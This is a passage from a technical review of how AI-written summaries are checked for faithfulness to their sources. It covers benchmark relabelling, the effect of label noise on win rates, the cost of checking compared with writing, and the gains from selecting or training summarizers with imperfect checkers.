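2. Three further model judges checked whether the reasons were complete, coherent and sound. The 344 statements that passed all three checks went to people.
3. Two of the researchers read each one and decided whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about the case was debatable.

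Two readers found that 117 labels were wrong, 159 cases were ambiguous, and the model was clearly wrong in only 68. The readers at first agreed only 52% of the time, so they reviewed many of the cases again to separate careless errors from real ambiguity.

Only a fifth of the ambiguous cases depended mainly on specialist or general knowledge. In 38%, the document was incomplete or indirect, for example because it gave only part of a name that the statement gave in full. In 30%, the wording had two meanings, and another 10% depended on how exact a number had to be, such as whether 1,000 could stand for 1,000.3.

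Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous cases raised the scores of all nine detectors in the comparison by 8 to 13 points. These are macro-F1 scores for six of them:

| Detector | Before | After | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 1st, unchanged |
| MiniCheck 7B (specialised) | 73.4 | 81.2 | 2nd to 5th |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 3rd to 2nd |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, trained on R1's reasoning | 70.8 | 82.9 | 4th to 3rd |
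| Llama 3.3 70B, trained on R1's reasoning | 69.7 | 81.7 | 5th to 4th |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 67.2 | 9th, unchanged |

Only MiniCheck changed rank relative to the others. It scored higher than o1 with the original labels but four points lower with the new ones. Seo and colleagues warn against applying their figure of 16% wrong or ambiguous cases to the full test sets, because they had first used a model to discard unclear statements and then balanced the labels.

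Seo and colleagues also scored the detectors on the ambiguous cases alone, using the original labels. MiniCheck scored 30.9 and o1 only 9.4, far less than guessing would give. They suspect that the test sets use different rules to label such cases. But a case entered this group only if a language model's verdict had differed from its label, so language models were bound to score badly on the group.

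The detectors' standards shifted easily with the prompt. GPT-4o accepted 91% of the statements that needed outside knowledge when the prompt had no examples, but 66% when it had nine worked examples. The drop for o3-mini was larger, from 81% to 44%. There were only about 32 such statements.

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) relabelled two sets of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval, in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* Each set has three expert annotators. In QAGS-C the majority decides whether a sentence is consistent, while a SummEval summary counts as consistent only if all three experts gave it full marks. If only one expert sees a problem, the summary can pass in QAGS-C but fails in SummEval.

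GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged every summary, gave a reason and quoted the first unsupported words they found. Two of the researchers then reviewed cases where the original label and the two models' judgments did not all agree. They saw the original label and both models' reasons, decided separately, and then discussed the cases they disagreed on. The numbers of changed labels are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

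| | QAGS-C | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 235 | 1,600 |
| Conflicts | 41 | 242 |
| Conflicts reviewed | 41 | 100 |
| Labels changed | 22 | 78 |
| Accuracy of GPT-5 Mini | 86.0% to 90.2% | 88.7% to about 91.0% |
| Accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7% to 96.2% | 86.9% to about 90.7% |

The final SummEval figures are estimates and are probably too low. They are close to what one gets by changing only the 78 labels. If the 142 unreviewed conflicts were resolved in the same proportions, Gemini would overtake GPT-5 Mini, with about 97% to GPT-5 Mini's 95%.

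Of the 100 labels that Atasoy and colleagues changed across the two sets, 72 went from faithful to unfaithful. In the earlier study by Seo and colleagues, most corrections went from unfaithful to faithful. Differing standards probably explain part of the difference. Atasoy and colleagues told their models to flag anything the article did not support, whereas the models in Seo and colleagues' study accepted most of the ambiguous statements. Relabelling may therefore replace one standard with another as well as correct mistakes.

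### Whether relabelling with models favours models

One objection to these studies is that models helped choose the new labels and then scored better on them. Part of the improvement is automatic, because the reviewers looked only at cases where a model and a label disagreed. They could change a label so that a model's error counted as correct, but they never found cases where the model and the label agreed but were both wrong.

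Even random decisions would have raised the scores. If Atasoy and colleagues had tossed a coin for each of the 41 conflicts in QAGS-C, each model would have been right on about half of them, for an expected accuracy of 91.3%. GPT-5 Mini scored 90.2% after the review, so its gain is not evidence that the old labels were wrong. The reviewers agreed with Gemini in 32 of the 41 conflicts, far more than expected by chance.

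Researchers in medicine face the same problem when they test a new diagnostic method and recheck only the samples on which it disagrees with the old one. In *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay*, a study of a test for two kinds of bacteria, such a recheck raised the measured sensitivity for one of them from 91% to 100% and the specificity from 96% to 100%. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* describes a more cautious approach. A third test agreed with the new system in 55 of 86 disagreements, but the researchers changed no results because the third test could not establish which of the other two was right.

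The reviewers may also have believed the models too readily. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label the themes in quotations from community meetings. People who saw a model's suggestions often adopted them, and the model then scored significantly higher when judged against their labels. Expert annotators were also influenced in *The LLM Effect* (2024), where the similarity between their labels and a model's rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they could see its suggestions.

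Choosing a theme is more subjective than checking a claim against an article, so models may have less influence on faithfulness labels. The reviewers in the study by Atasoy and colleagues did not simply follow the models. They agreed with the models in 43 of 44 cases where both models named an error that the label had missed, but in only 27 of 40 where both models passed a summary that the label called unfaithful. This difference is sensible if the errors are real and easy to confirm, but it could also arise if a specific complaint swayed reviewers more than a bare statement that the summary was faithful.

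The objection therefore casts more doubt on how much detectors improved than on whether the old labels contain mistakes. If the article gives one date and the summary another, the summary is wrong no matter who noticed. Disputed cases can't be settled by such a direct comparison, so a persuasive reason from a model can decide the label.

As a precaution, Seo and colleagues excluded from the comparison the four models that had screened the labels. They still included close relatives of those models. For example, o1 and the screening model o3-mini are both made by OpenAI. MiniCheck, the only specialised detector in the comparison, fell three places. This may be partly because no specialised detector took part in the screening, so nobody looked for labels that such a detector would have marked differently.

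Reviewers can also work without seeing the models' output, as the annotators did in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), a correction of two logic datasets. This prevents anchoring, but the reviewers will miss some errors that a model would have flagged. A fuller test of the labels would include a random sample of cases where the models and the label agree. It could also include some false complaints, to measure how often reviewers accept them.

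### How label noise shrinks a win rate

Disagreement also affects experiments in which people choose the better of two summaries. Suppose two labellers judge the same pairs, each picks the wrong summary with probability $e$, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

$$a = (1-e)^2 + e^2 \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad 1 - 2e = \sqrt{2a-1}$$

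If two labellers agree on 75% of comparisons, about the rate in OpenAI's 2022 experiment, then $1-2e$ is 0.71 and each labeller's error rate, $e$, is about 15%.

Now suppose that the summary a judge selects is truly better in a share $w$ of comparisons. A labeller will prefer it when it is better and the labeller is right, or when it is worse and the labeller is wrong:

$$\text{measured win rate} = w(1-e) + (1-w)e = 50\% + (1-2e)(w - 50\%)$$

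The measured win rate is therefore 71% as far from 50% as the true win rate, so a true win rate of 60% appears as 57%. Detecting the smaller difference takes about twice as many comparisons, because the number needed is proportional to the inverse square of the difference. GD, GC and CD gaps measured in win rates shrink by the same factor but keep their signs.

Agreement varies with the difficulty of the comparison. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons of summaries and 80% of the easiest. When they had discussed the pair, they agreed about 95% of the time. Labellers agreed with researchers about 73% of the time.

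| Agreement | Error rate of each person | Share of the true distance that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 23% | 55% |
| 73% | 16% | 68% |
| 75% | 15% | 71% |
| 80% | 11% | 77% |
| 95% | 3% | 95% |

The same study allows a rough check of the assumption that mistakes are independent. Taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If labellers and researchers made mistakes independently and at the same rate, agreement should have risen to 78%.

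But this check cannot detect mistakes that everyone makes. If labellers and researchers all overlook the same subtle inconsistency, they will agree, and the formula will overestimate their accuracy.

The formula also assumes that one summary in each pair is truly better. If one labeller accepts the Masters wins as a paraphrase and another counts them as an unsupported addition, neither has made a mistake, and the win rate depends partly on how many labellers hold each view. The rise to 95% after discussion suggests that most disagreements were not of this kind, although people may also agree after a discussion without being convinced.

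## Whether checking a summary takes less work than writing one

A summary is much harder to check than a finished puzzle, which is clearly easier to check than to solve. A hard Sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid in a minute or two by looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box.

### Checking a puzzle and checking a summary

In the 3-SAT task set by Saunders and colleagues, a solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. One of their examples has nine variables and so 512 possible answers, and a puzzle with 100 variables would have about 10³⁰. Given an answer, a checker only has to read the list once, however long the solver searched.

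A writer doesn't have to search for a faithful summary, because copying almost any sentence from the document produces one. The hard part is choosing what matters and condensing it, but a faithfulness check doesn't assess either. The checker also has to compare the summary with a much longer document.

Saunders and colleagues also mention hash functions, which make a better comparison. A hash function turns a text into a short code. Finding a text that produces a given code is very hard, but checking a proposed text is easy. Computing the code for a given text is easy, and the obvious way to check the result is to compute it again, so they expect little or no GD gap for that task. Summarizing is more like computing the code, except that a document has many acceptable summaries and only one code.

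| Step | Writer | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Picks passages and can skip difficult ones | Has to deal with every claim in the summary |
| Finding evidence | Has the passage in view | Splits the summary into claims and looks for the evidence for each |
| Comparing | Copies or restates the passage | Decides whether the claim means the same as the passage |
| Stopping | Stops when the summary is long enough | Stops on finding support or a contradiction, and otherwise searches to the end |

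The last step makes some verdicts take much more work than others. In the article about the London mayoralty, one sentence confirms that Goldsmith took 70% of the vote, and the same part of the article shows that Boff did not win. But the checker can reject "2016" as unsupported only after reading the whole article and finding that it neither states nor implies the year. Current models add unsupported material more often than they contradict the source, so checkers most often need the verdict that takes the most work.

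If $c$ stands for a claim and $p$ for a passage or combination of passages, the two verdicts are

$$\text{faithful: } \forall c\ \exists p:\ p \vDash c \qquad\qquad \text{unfaithful: } \exists c\ \forall p:\ p \nvDash c$$

A claim in a summary may follow from two sentences of the document together but from neither alone. A checker that considers each sentence separately will therefore wrongly reject some claims that a writer reached by connecting two facts. A document of 100 sentences has 4,950 pairs of sentences, though people don't read them pair by pair.

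### How errors add up over claims

A checker rejects a summary if it flags even one claim, so a small rate of wrongly flagged claims becomes a much larger rate of wrongly rejected summaries. Suppose a checker wrongly flags 2% of faithful claims, and that these errors are independent. It will pass a faithful summary of ten claims with probability $0.98^{10}$, or about 82%, and reject it about 18% of the time.

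More generally, let $f$ be the false-alarm rate per claim and $r$ the recall per claim. Take summaries of $n$ claims that are either entirely faithful or have exactly one bad claim. Then

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = 1-(1-f)^n \qquad \text{recall} = 1-(1-r)(1-f)^{n-1}$$

Subtracting one from the other gives Youden's J for whole summaries:

$$J = (r-f)(1-f)^{n-1}$$

Each extra claim therefore multiplies J by $1-f$. The table assumes 70% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate per claim.

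| Claims in the summary | Faithful summaries flagged | Unfaithful summaries flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 70% | 84% |
| 10 | 18% | 75% | 78% |
| 24 | 38% | 81% | 71% |

Recall rises with summary length only because the checker sometimes flags a faithful claim in an unfaithful summary, and so rejects the summary correctly but for the wrong claim. To keep false alarms on ten-claim summaries down to 5%, the checker would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% per claim.

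In tests by Ding and colleagues, GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 6% of faithful sentences. If its false alarms were independent, it would reject a faithful five-sentence summary 27% of the time, about as often as it would write an unfaithful one. False alarms probably cluster in difficult documents, so it may reject fewer faithful summaries than that.

The number of claims also depends on which model splits the text. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, GPT-4o divided news articles and privacy policies into an average of 22 claims each, and Gemma-27b divided them into 14. With the same 2% false-alarm rate per claim, a checker would raise at least one false alarm 36% of the time with 22 claims and 25% of the time with 14. Smaller claims may be easier to judge, which would offset some of the difference.

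### How long checking takes people

The estimated half hour per item for FRANK and the 85 seconds per item for SummEdits are both times for checking. FRANK's annotators had to find any errors in a summary and also classify them. The half hour probably combines several people's time, since three annotators labelled each sentence.

Annotating SummEdits was faster because the annotators hired by Laban and colleagues knew which words had changed, as GPT-4 did in the oracle test, and could read a document once to check about 30 items. If reading the document and approving the original summary took 15 minutes, that would add only 30 seconds to each item. Someone who checks a single new summary has neither advantage.

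OpenAI's labellers took about six minutes to list the flaws in a topic-based summary without help. At 250 words a minute, a person can read about 1,500 words in that time, roughly the length of the longest texts in most of that study. The labellers therefore probably spent much of the time reading, which a writer also has to do. In the main experiment with critiques, labellers spent about one more minute for each additional flaw they reported.

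Six minutes may also be too short for a thorough check. Saunders and colleagues told labellers in the main experiment to take long enough to cover all possible criticisms at least 90% of the time, but without help the labellers still missed most of the planted flaws. People evidently stop searching before they have ruled out every error, so measured times understate the work a complete check takes.

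The quotations saved labellers just under a minute, but they supported the model's critiques rather than the summary itself, so this result doesn't show how much time a well-referenced summary would save.

### Misreadings that recur

When the same model writes and checks a summary, it may repeat its mistakes. In the OpenAI example, a story supposedly set in a medieval kingdom ends with thanks to "Minecraft Steve". A model that misses the reference to the video game when writing will probably miss it again when checking. If the model understood the name but happened to write a poor sentence, it is more likely to catch the mistake when checking.

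Suppose a model catches 70% of the errors in other models' summaries, but half of the errors in its own summaries come from misreadings that it always repeats when checking. If it catches 70% of the rest, it catches only 35% of its own errors. Its false-alarm rate could stay the same, and a test on other models' summaries would not reveal the drop.

The evidence that a model repeats its own misreadings when it checks a summary is mostly indirect. SummExecEdit showed that different models share blind spots, and the overlap is probably greater when the same model writes and checks. Models also accept unsupported claims that match what they already know, and the same knowledge could have led them to write those claims.

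However, the models in the OpenAI experiment must have recognised some flaws in their own drafts, because their critiques helped to pick the better of two drafts. But most of those critiques concerned omissions, which a model can notice without having misread anything.

Existing studies of models checking their own summaries do not establish how often a model repeats a misreading when it checks. A direct test would compare the share of its own errors that a model catches with the share it catches of equally difficult errors by another model.

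### Making a single claim cheap to check

The comparison so far somewhat overstates the work of checking, because developers can divide it up. A small model can judge one claim against one passage, even if it could never write a good summary. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that its detector of the same name, with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4's accuracy at checking claims for a four-hundredth of the cost. The detector learned from examples generated by GPT-4 to check every fact in a claim and to combine information from several sentences. FaithLens later came close to GPT-5.2's performance at a similarly large saving.

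These savings in money and computation are real, but every claim still needs checking, and splitting a summary into separate claims can hide an error. For example, "Scientists ran successful trials and then sequenced the virus's DNA" puts two true statements in the wrong order. If a program splits it into "Scientists ran successful trials" and "Scientists sequenced the virus's DNA", both pass. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) lists reversed causes, changed orders and shifted quantities among the errors that remain hard to detect reliably, and notes that they are common in claims that require synthesis.

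Citations could save even more work. The writer already has the evidence in view, so it can add a paragraph number to each claim with little extra effort. The checker can then read only the cited paragraph and reject the claim if that paragraph does not support it. This test is stricter than a test of faithfulness, because a claim that the document supports would still fail if it cited the wrong paragraph.

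Citations work best for claims whose evidence is in one place. They help less when the evidence is spread out, or when a quotation makes sense only in context.

In theory, long documents should also favour the checker, because a writer has to read the whole document to decide what is important, while someone checking a single claim may need only a page. But the checker has to find that page. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) measured how accurately models checked claims as the text they received grew from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy tended to fall even when the text contained the necessary evidence, although Qwen3-32B was fairly stable.

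### Checking claims about books

Books are a good test of whether checking takes less work than writing, because summarizing a book takes a lot of work, while a single claim about it is still only a sentence long. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) had five models summarize 26 recent books and used GPT-4 to split the summaries into 3,158 claims, about 24 per summary. They told GPT-4 to keep the time, place and cause with each claim where possible, to preserve the links between events.

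The annotators had already read the books for pleasure. They judged each claim, explained their verdicts, quoted evidence and commented on each summary as a whole. This took about 11 hours for the five summaries of one book, or a little over five minutes per claim, and cost $40 per summary. Finding evidence sometimes took longer than judging the claim. One annotator could tell "right away" whether a claim about a theme was true but had trouble finding a quotation to prove it. Another said that an accurate citation for a claim about the author's style would be the whole book.

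Claude 3 Opus wrote the most faithful summaries. Annotators rated 91% of its claims faithful, 7% partly supported and 2% unfaithful. It was also the best checker when given the whole book and one claim at a time, but its F1 score on unfaithful claims, which combines precision and recall, was only 58.2. A checker that flagged every claim as unfaithful would have scored about 17.

If the score of 58.2 reflects equal recall and precision, Claude caught about 40 of the 69 unfaithful claims in the test and wrongly flagged 29 of the 654 faithful ones. That is a false-alarm rate of 4.4% per claim, but if the errors were independent, about 65% of faithful summaries with 23 claims would receive at least one false flag.

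Claude's scores for writing and checking are on different scales, and the claims came from several writers, so the scores don't measure the gap between the two tasks. But checking clearly did not take less computation. The books averaged about 121,000 tokens, so checking a summary of 24 claims one by one meant processing nearly 3 million tokens. Writing the summary took roughly one pass through the book, plus merging partial summaries. Checking several claims at once would take less computation but might be less accurate.

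Kim and colleagues also gave models the annotators' quotations, which are similar to citations, instead of the book. The models did worse with the quotations than with the whole book or with passages found by a search program, probably because the quotations were often short and lacked context. A citation may therefore need to point to a full passage and not just the sentence that seems to prove the claim.

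*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) introduces NoCha, a test made from claims about 67 books. The claims, most of them written by readers, come in pairs that differ in one respect, so that one is true and the other false. A model is given the whole book with one claim at a time and must judge both claims correctly to get credit for the pair. Random guessing scores 25%, and a model that always gives the same answer scores zero.

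One example on the NoCha website is about a character who studies a key to learn what type of portal it opens. The true claim is that she fails, and the false one is that she succeeds. She fails because the "key" is a cure for a poison, so finding the scene where she examines it may not be enough to tell which claim is true.

People who had read the same books judged 148 of 152 claims correctly, or 97.4%. GPT-4o scored highest among the models, judging both claims correctly in 55.8% of pairs. If its errors on the two claims in a pair were independent, it would have judged about 75% of single claims correctly. Claude 3 Opus scored 49.4% of pairs, and every open model scored below 25%.

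The study's pay rates give some evidence of how much work writing and checking take for people who already know a book. Readers received $3 to $5 for writing a pair of claims, or $1.50 to $2.50 per claim, and $1.66 to $2.77 for checking a claim. Pay is a rough guide to effort, and writing a pair also included explaining it, but checking evidently did not take much less work.

Accuracy varied with how much of the book a claim required. In a sample of 121 pairs, 12% required only a sentence or two of evidence, 40% a longer passage and 48% reasoning over the whole book. The stronger models averaged 59.8% on pairs that required a sentence or two and 41.6% on those that required the whole book. GPT-4 Turbo scored 40.2% on NoCha even though it found every sentence planted in a long text in another test, so finding text was not the only difficulty.

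Still, a checker could skip most of the book and keep some of its accuracy. Karpinska and colleagues used a search program to give GPT-4o the 50 most relevant excerpts, about a seventh of an average book. On the pairs they used to compare models, it scored 51.0% with the excerpts and 58.2% with the whole book. With only five excerpts it scored 28.9%, barely better than guessing. Checking one claim can therefore take much less reading than writing a summary, but that saving can disappear when a summary makes two dozen claims about different parts of the book.

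All these models are from 2024, and the newest NoCha scores are for small or inexpensive models. In *ClueWeaver*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) scored single claims instead of pairs, so guessing gives about 50%. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 64.9%, GPT-5 nano 60.4% and Gemma-4-31B 59.5%. These scores are consistent with a test of 111 claims, which would have a margin of error of about nine points either way. Karpinska and colleagues released only their claims about classic novels, so the test probably used those, and the models may have known the books from training. A search found no recent scores for the most capable models, which may do much better.

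ClueWeaver uses one small model to search sections of the book for relevant passages and another to judge the claim and cite the paragraphs it relied on. The system scored 61.3%, while the small model it was built from scored 49.5% when given as much of the book as it could process at once. Some of the difference may be due to chance, but it suggests that separating the search from the judgement can help a weak checker. The system still makes far too many errors to check a summary with 24 claims.

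## How much a summary writer gains from a checker

A checker that makes many mistakes can still improve a writer's summaries, as long as it ranks faithful drafts above unfaithful ones more often than the reverse. The simplest way to use it is to write two drafts and keep the one it ranks higher, as Saunders and colleagues did in 2022. How much this helps depends on how often the writer produces an unfaithful draft and how good the checker is.

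### The gain from choosing between two drafts

Suppose a share $p$ of a writer's drafts is unfaithful. The checker gives each of two drafts a yes-or-no verdict and keeps the one it passes, or picks at random if the verdicts match. Its choice matters only when exactly one draft is faithful, which happens with probability $2p(1-p)$. A random choice would then be right half the time, while the checker is right with a probability equal to its balanced accuracy, $B$. The share of faithful summaries therefore rises by

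$$\text{gain} = 2p(1-p)\left(B-\tfrac{1}{2}\right) = p(1-p)(2B-1)$$

This assumes that errors in the two drafts are independent of each other, and that the checker's mistakes on the two drafts are too.

Suppose a writer and a checker are each about as good as GPT-5 was in the tests by Ding and colleagues. Each summary has five sentences, and 6% of sentences are unfaithful, so about 27% of summaries are flawed. The checker catches 71% of unfaithful sentences and wrongly flags 6% of faithful ones, and it rejects any summary with a flagged sentence. If each flawed summary has only one unfaithful sentence, the checker rejects 77% of the flawed summaries and 27% of the faithful ones. Its balanced accuracy on whole summaries is then about 75%.

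Out of 1,000 documents, 539 will have two faithful drafts, 71 will have two unfaithful drafts, and 390 will have one of each. Without a checker, 734 of the final summaries would be faithful. The checker picks the right draft for 294 of the 390 mixed pairs, which brings the total to 833. A perfect checker would bring it to 929. The checker therefore raises the faithful share from about 73% to 83%, roughly half the gain a perfect checker would give.

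Part of the loss comes from using yes-or-no verdicts. In about half of all pairs, both drafts get the same verdict, so the choice between them is a guess. A graded score, like the flaw score in the 2022 experiment, could separate some of these drafts.

### What a study would measure

A gain of 10 percentage points looks smaller as a win rate. If people compare the selected draft with an ordinary one on faithfulness alone, they will call a tie whenever both are faithful or both are flawed. With ties counted as half, the win rate is 50% plus half the gain, or about 55%. With a perfect checker, it would be only about 60%.

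Disagreement among labellers shrinks the measured gain further. If they agreed on 75% of comparisons, as in the 2022 experiment, a study would measure about 53.5% for this checker and 57% for a perfect one. The study would need about 1,600 comparisons to have an 80% chance of telling 53.5% from 50%, if labellers have to pick a winner each time.

Labelling each summary as faithful or unfaithful may understate the gain less. Si and colleagues cite a rate of 6.6% wrong labels for two benchmarks. If those errors were spread at random over faithful and unfaithful summaries, a true gain of 9.9 points would appear as 8.6 points.

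### When most flags are wrong

Of 1,000 sentences by the writer in the example, 60 are unfaithful, and the checker catches 43 of them. It also wrongly flags 56 of the 940 faithful sentences, so only 43% of its flags are correct. If the writer improved until only 1% of its sentences were unfaithful, 11% of the same checker's flags would be correct.

Real detectors show the same problem on whole summaries. *HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested several on summaries from RAGTruth, an older dataset with human labels. GPT-4o caught 86% of the unfaithful summaries, but only half of the summaries it flagged were unfaithful. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 97%, and about a third of those it flagged were unfaithful.

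False flags do the most harm when a person has to investigate each one. When a checker is choosing between drafts, a false flag often replaces one faithful draft with another. False flags can also do little harm when the writer automatically rewrites flagged sentences. If it rewrote all 99 flagged sentences, and 6% of the new sentences were unfaithful, the number of unfaithful sentences would fall from 60 to about 23. This assumes the writer is no more likely to make an error when rewriting an unfaithful sentence than a faithful one, which doesn't hold if it misread the document.

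### Shared errors, weaker writers and more drafts

Two draft summaries of the same document often share an error. At the extreme, a model might misread the same 27% of documents every time and summarize the rest faithfully. No pair would then contain one good draft and one bad one, so even a perfect checker would not help. If shared errors only halved the number of such pairs, the gain in the example would fall from 10 points to 5.

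A checker adds less if it shares the writer's misreadings. If it caught only 35% of the writer's unfaithful sentences instead of 71%, the gain would be about 4 points with independent drafts and 2 points with half as many mixed pairs.

The writer's own error rate has a less obvious effect. This table keeps the checker's balanced accuracy at 75% and the drafts independent.

| Unfaithful drafts | Faithful summaries without the checker | With the checker | Gain | Share of unfaithful summaries avoided |
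|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 97% | 2 points | 48% |
| 27% | 73% | 83% | 10 points | 37% |
| 50% | 50% | 63% | 13 points | 25% |
| 85% | 15% | 21% | 6 points | 8% |

The gain in points is largest when half of the drafts are unfaithful, because pairs with one faithful and one unfaithful draft are then most common. As a writer improves beyond that level, the gain shrinks, but the checker removes a larger share of the remaining unfaithful summaries. For the best writer in the table, a gain of 2 points nearly halves the number of unfaithful summaries. However, the assumption that errors in the two drafts are independent is least plausible for such a writer, because its few mistakes probably cluster in difficult documents.

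More drafts help up to a point. In the example, choosing at random among the drafts that pass gives 89% faithful summaries with four drafts and 90% with eight. The share of faithful summaries can't go above 90%, because one in ten of the summaries this checker passes is unfaithful. With a perfect checker, four drafts would be enough to reach 99%.

Longer summaries contain more errors to avoid but also cause more false alarms. Going from five sentences to ten would leave the gain almost unchanged, at about 9 points, for the writer with 6% unfaithful sentences, and raise it from 2.4 points to 3.2 for a writer with 1%.

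### Three causes of a small gain

A measured win rate of 52% could result from a good writer, a poor checker or noisy labels. Changing any one of these in the example is enough to produce that result.

| Situation | Unfaithful drafts | Checker's balanced accuracy | Labellers' agreement | True gain | Measured win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 27% | 75% | 75% | 10 points | 53.5% |
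| Better writer | 13% | 75% | 75% | 6 points | 52% |
| Poorer checker | 27% | 64% | 75% | 6 points | 52% |
| Noisier labels | 27% | 75% | 58% | 10 points | 52% |

If the writer is good, selection can't improve summaries of ordinary documents much, and harder documents would make a more useful test. If the checker is poor, the solution is to use a better checker or a graded score instead of a verdict. If the labels are noisy, selection already works better than it appears to, and the study needs more labellers or clearer rules for disputed cases.

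Researchers can separate the three by having people label a sample of drafts, scoring the checker on that sample, and having two people judge the same comparisons. The sample should include pairs of drafts of the same document, to show how often exactly one is faithful. If that is rare because the drafts share errors, a second writer with different weaknesses may help more than a better checker.

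### Reranking whole drafts and single sentences

Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, had models write 16 candidate summaries of each news article. They ranked the candidates by combining two scores, with a quarter of the weight on a detector's comparison of the candidate with the article and three-quarters on the candidate's agreement with 64 other summaries by the same model.

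Weaker summarizers gained far more from reranking than a stronger one. On XSum, a set of articles with one-sentence summaries, reranking raised the average score of three older models from 45.7 to 66.7 on FENICE, a detector not used in the reranking. Llama-3 rose only from 88.0 to 90.4. The older models' drafts were also sampled more randomly than usual, which left more errors to remove.

People noticed much less of a difference. Three annotators rated summaries of 50 other articles for factuality from 1 to 5. BART, one of the older summarizers, averaged 4.79 without reranking and between 4.74 and 4.87 with three versions of it. The gain was most likely small because BART already wrote well enough to score near the maximum, which left little room for improvement. The drafts for this test came from a more careful search method, and gains in automatic scores were also small or absent with that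 method. Noisy ratings may have contributed too. Soetedjo and colleagues report strong agreement among annotators, but they measured it on rankings and used only the two annotators who agreed most on each article, which makes agreement look higher than it was.

They also calculated the score an ideal selector would achieve. On the other news set, CNN/DailyMail, reranking raised the older models' average score on FIZZ, another detector, from 39 to 52, while always choosing the candidate with the highest FIZZ score gave 84. The gap is weaker evidence of room for improvement than it looks, because FIZZ makes mistakes, and choosing the highest-scoring of 16 candidates partly selects those whose scores are too high.

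Relying on agreement among drafts removes an error that appears in only one draft, but it favours an error that most of them share. For example, if most summaries of the passage about the two "Hourglasses" credited the song to James Taylor, this method would favour that mistake.

*Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2026) selects single sentences instead of whole drafts. Its program pools the sentences from several drafts and scores each for relevance and support in the source. It then picks a fixed number, avoiding repetition, and puts them in the order of the source.

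Sentence selection can keep the four good sentences in a draft and drop the one bad one. About 98% of the sentences that the example's checker passes are faithful, so a summary made of five such sentences is faithful about 91% of the time. Two drafts would usually provide enough passed sentences, although many of them would repeat the same facts.

In Wang and colleagues' human test, people preferred the selected summary in 61 of 100 pairs and the ordinary one in 26. Counting the other 13 as ties gives a win rate of 67.5%, above the 60% that a perfect checker would get in the example. But people were judging overall quality. The average rating for consistency with the source rose by 0.4 points out of 5, less than the 0.6 to 0.9 for relevance, clarity and conciseness. Only one person judged each pair, so the study gives no estimate of label noise.

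As expected, the automatic scores rose more where the summaries had more errors to begin with. On sets of several news stories, Llama-3-8B's score from the detector MiniCheck rose from 60 to 83. On single articles, BART's score rose from 95 to 98. Wang and colleagues caution that some of the improvement may arise because the detectors used to select drafts resemble those used to score them. They also note that selection can't remove an error that appears in every draft.

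### Training the writer with a checker

Selection requires extra drafts for every summary, while training uses the checker's verdicts once, to change the writer. Training can also get more out of a weak checker, because random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of examples. The writer may still learn the checker's systematic mistakes, which don't cancel out.

Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson trained four writers this way in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026). Each writer produced two similarly worded summaries of every document, so that the training could focus on small factual differences. Two lightweight detectors, one of them SummaC, scored both summaries. The researchers discarded the pairs on which the detectors disagreed, about 30%, and trained the writer to prefer the higher-scoring summary in each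 remaining pair. The table gives scores on XSum from AlignScore, a detector not used in the training.

| Writer | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 | 86.6 | +24.7 |
| GPT-J | 59.7 | 75.8 | +16.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 86.1 | 88.7 | +2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 82.5 | 83.2 | +0.7 |

The weakest writers again gained most, but the small DeepSeek model started out weaker than Llama and still gained less. Ye and colleagues suspect that some of its errors arise in the reasoning it writes before the summary, which the detectors didn't receive.

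The quality of the checker mattered most for the stronger writers. Training with only one detector sometimes lowered Llama's and DeepSeek's scores, so a checker good enough to improve BART can still harm a stronger writer. Training with both detectors raised their scores in most settings, and discarding the disputed pairs usually helped further.

Part of the improvement may come from writing less, since the trained models left out some details that they might have got wrong. GPT-4o mini tended to prefer summaries with more detail, and when it compared overall quality on XSum, it preferred the trained Llama's summaries to the original ones only 42% of the time.

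Yu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to find unsupported passages and then used this checker to reward other small models' responses in reinforcement learning. A response with no flagged passages earned a full point, and the penalty for flagged passages grew with their share of the text. A second reward, for good writing, applied only to responses that passed. On 831 documents from Vectara's original leaderboard, the share of Qwen3-4B's summaries that the checker flagged fell by more than 85%.

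The true improvement could be much smaller, because the checker that supplied the reward also measured the result. On RAGTruth's summaries, it caught 61% of the unfaithful ones, and 81% of its flags were right. Suppose it has the same recall on a set with 100 unfaithful summaries, and training removes 85% of the 61 it catches but none of the 39 it misses. About 48 unfaithful summaries would remain, a fall of 52%. The fall would be larger if training also reduced the errors that the checker misses, and smaller if the writer had partly learned to make such errors. A different detector could help show which happened, but it might miss the same errors, so the best test would be for people to label summaries from before and after training.
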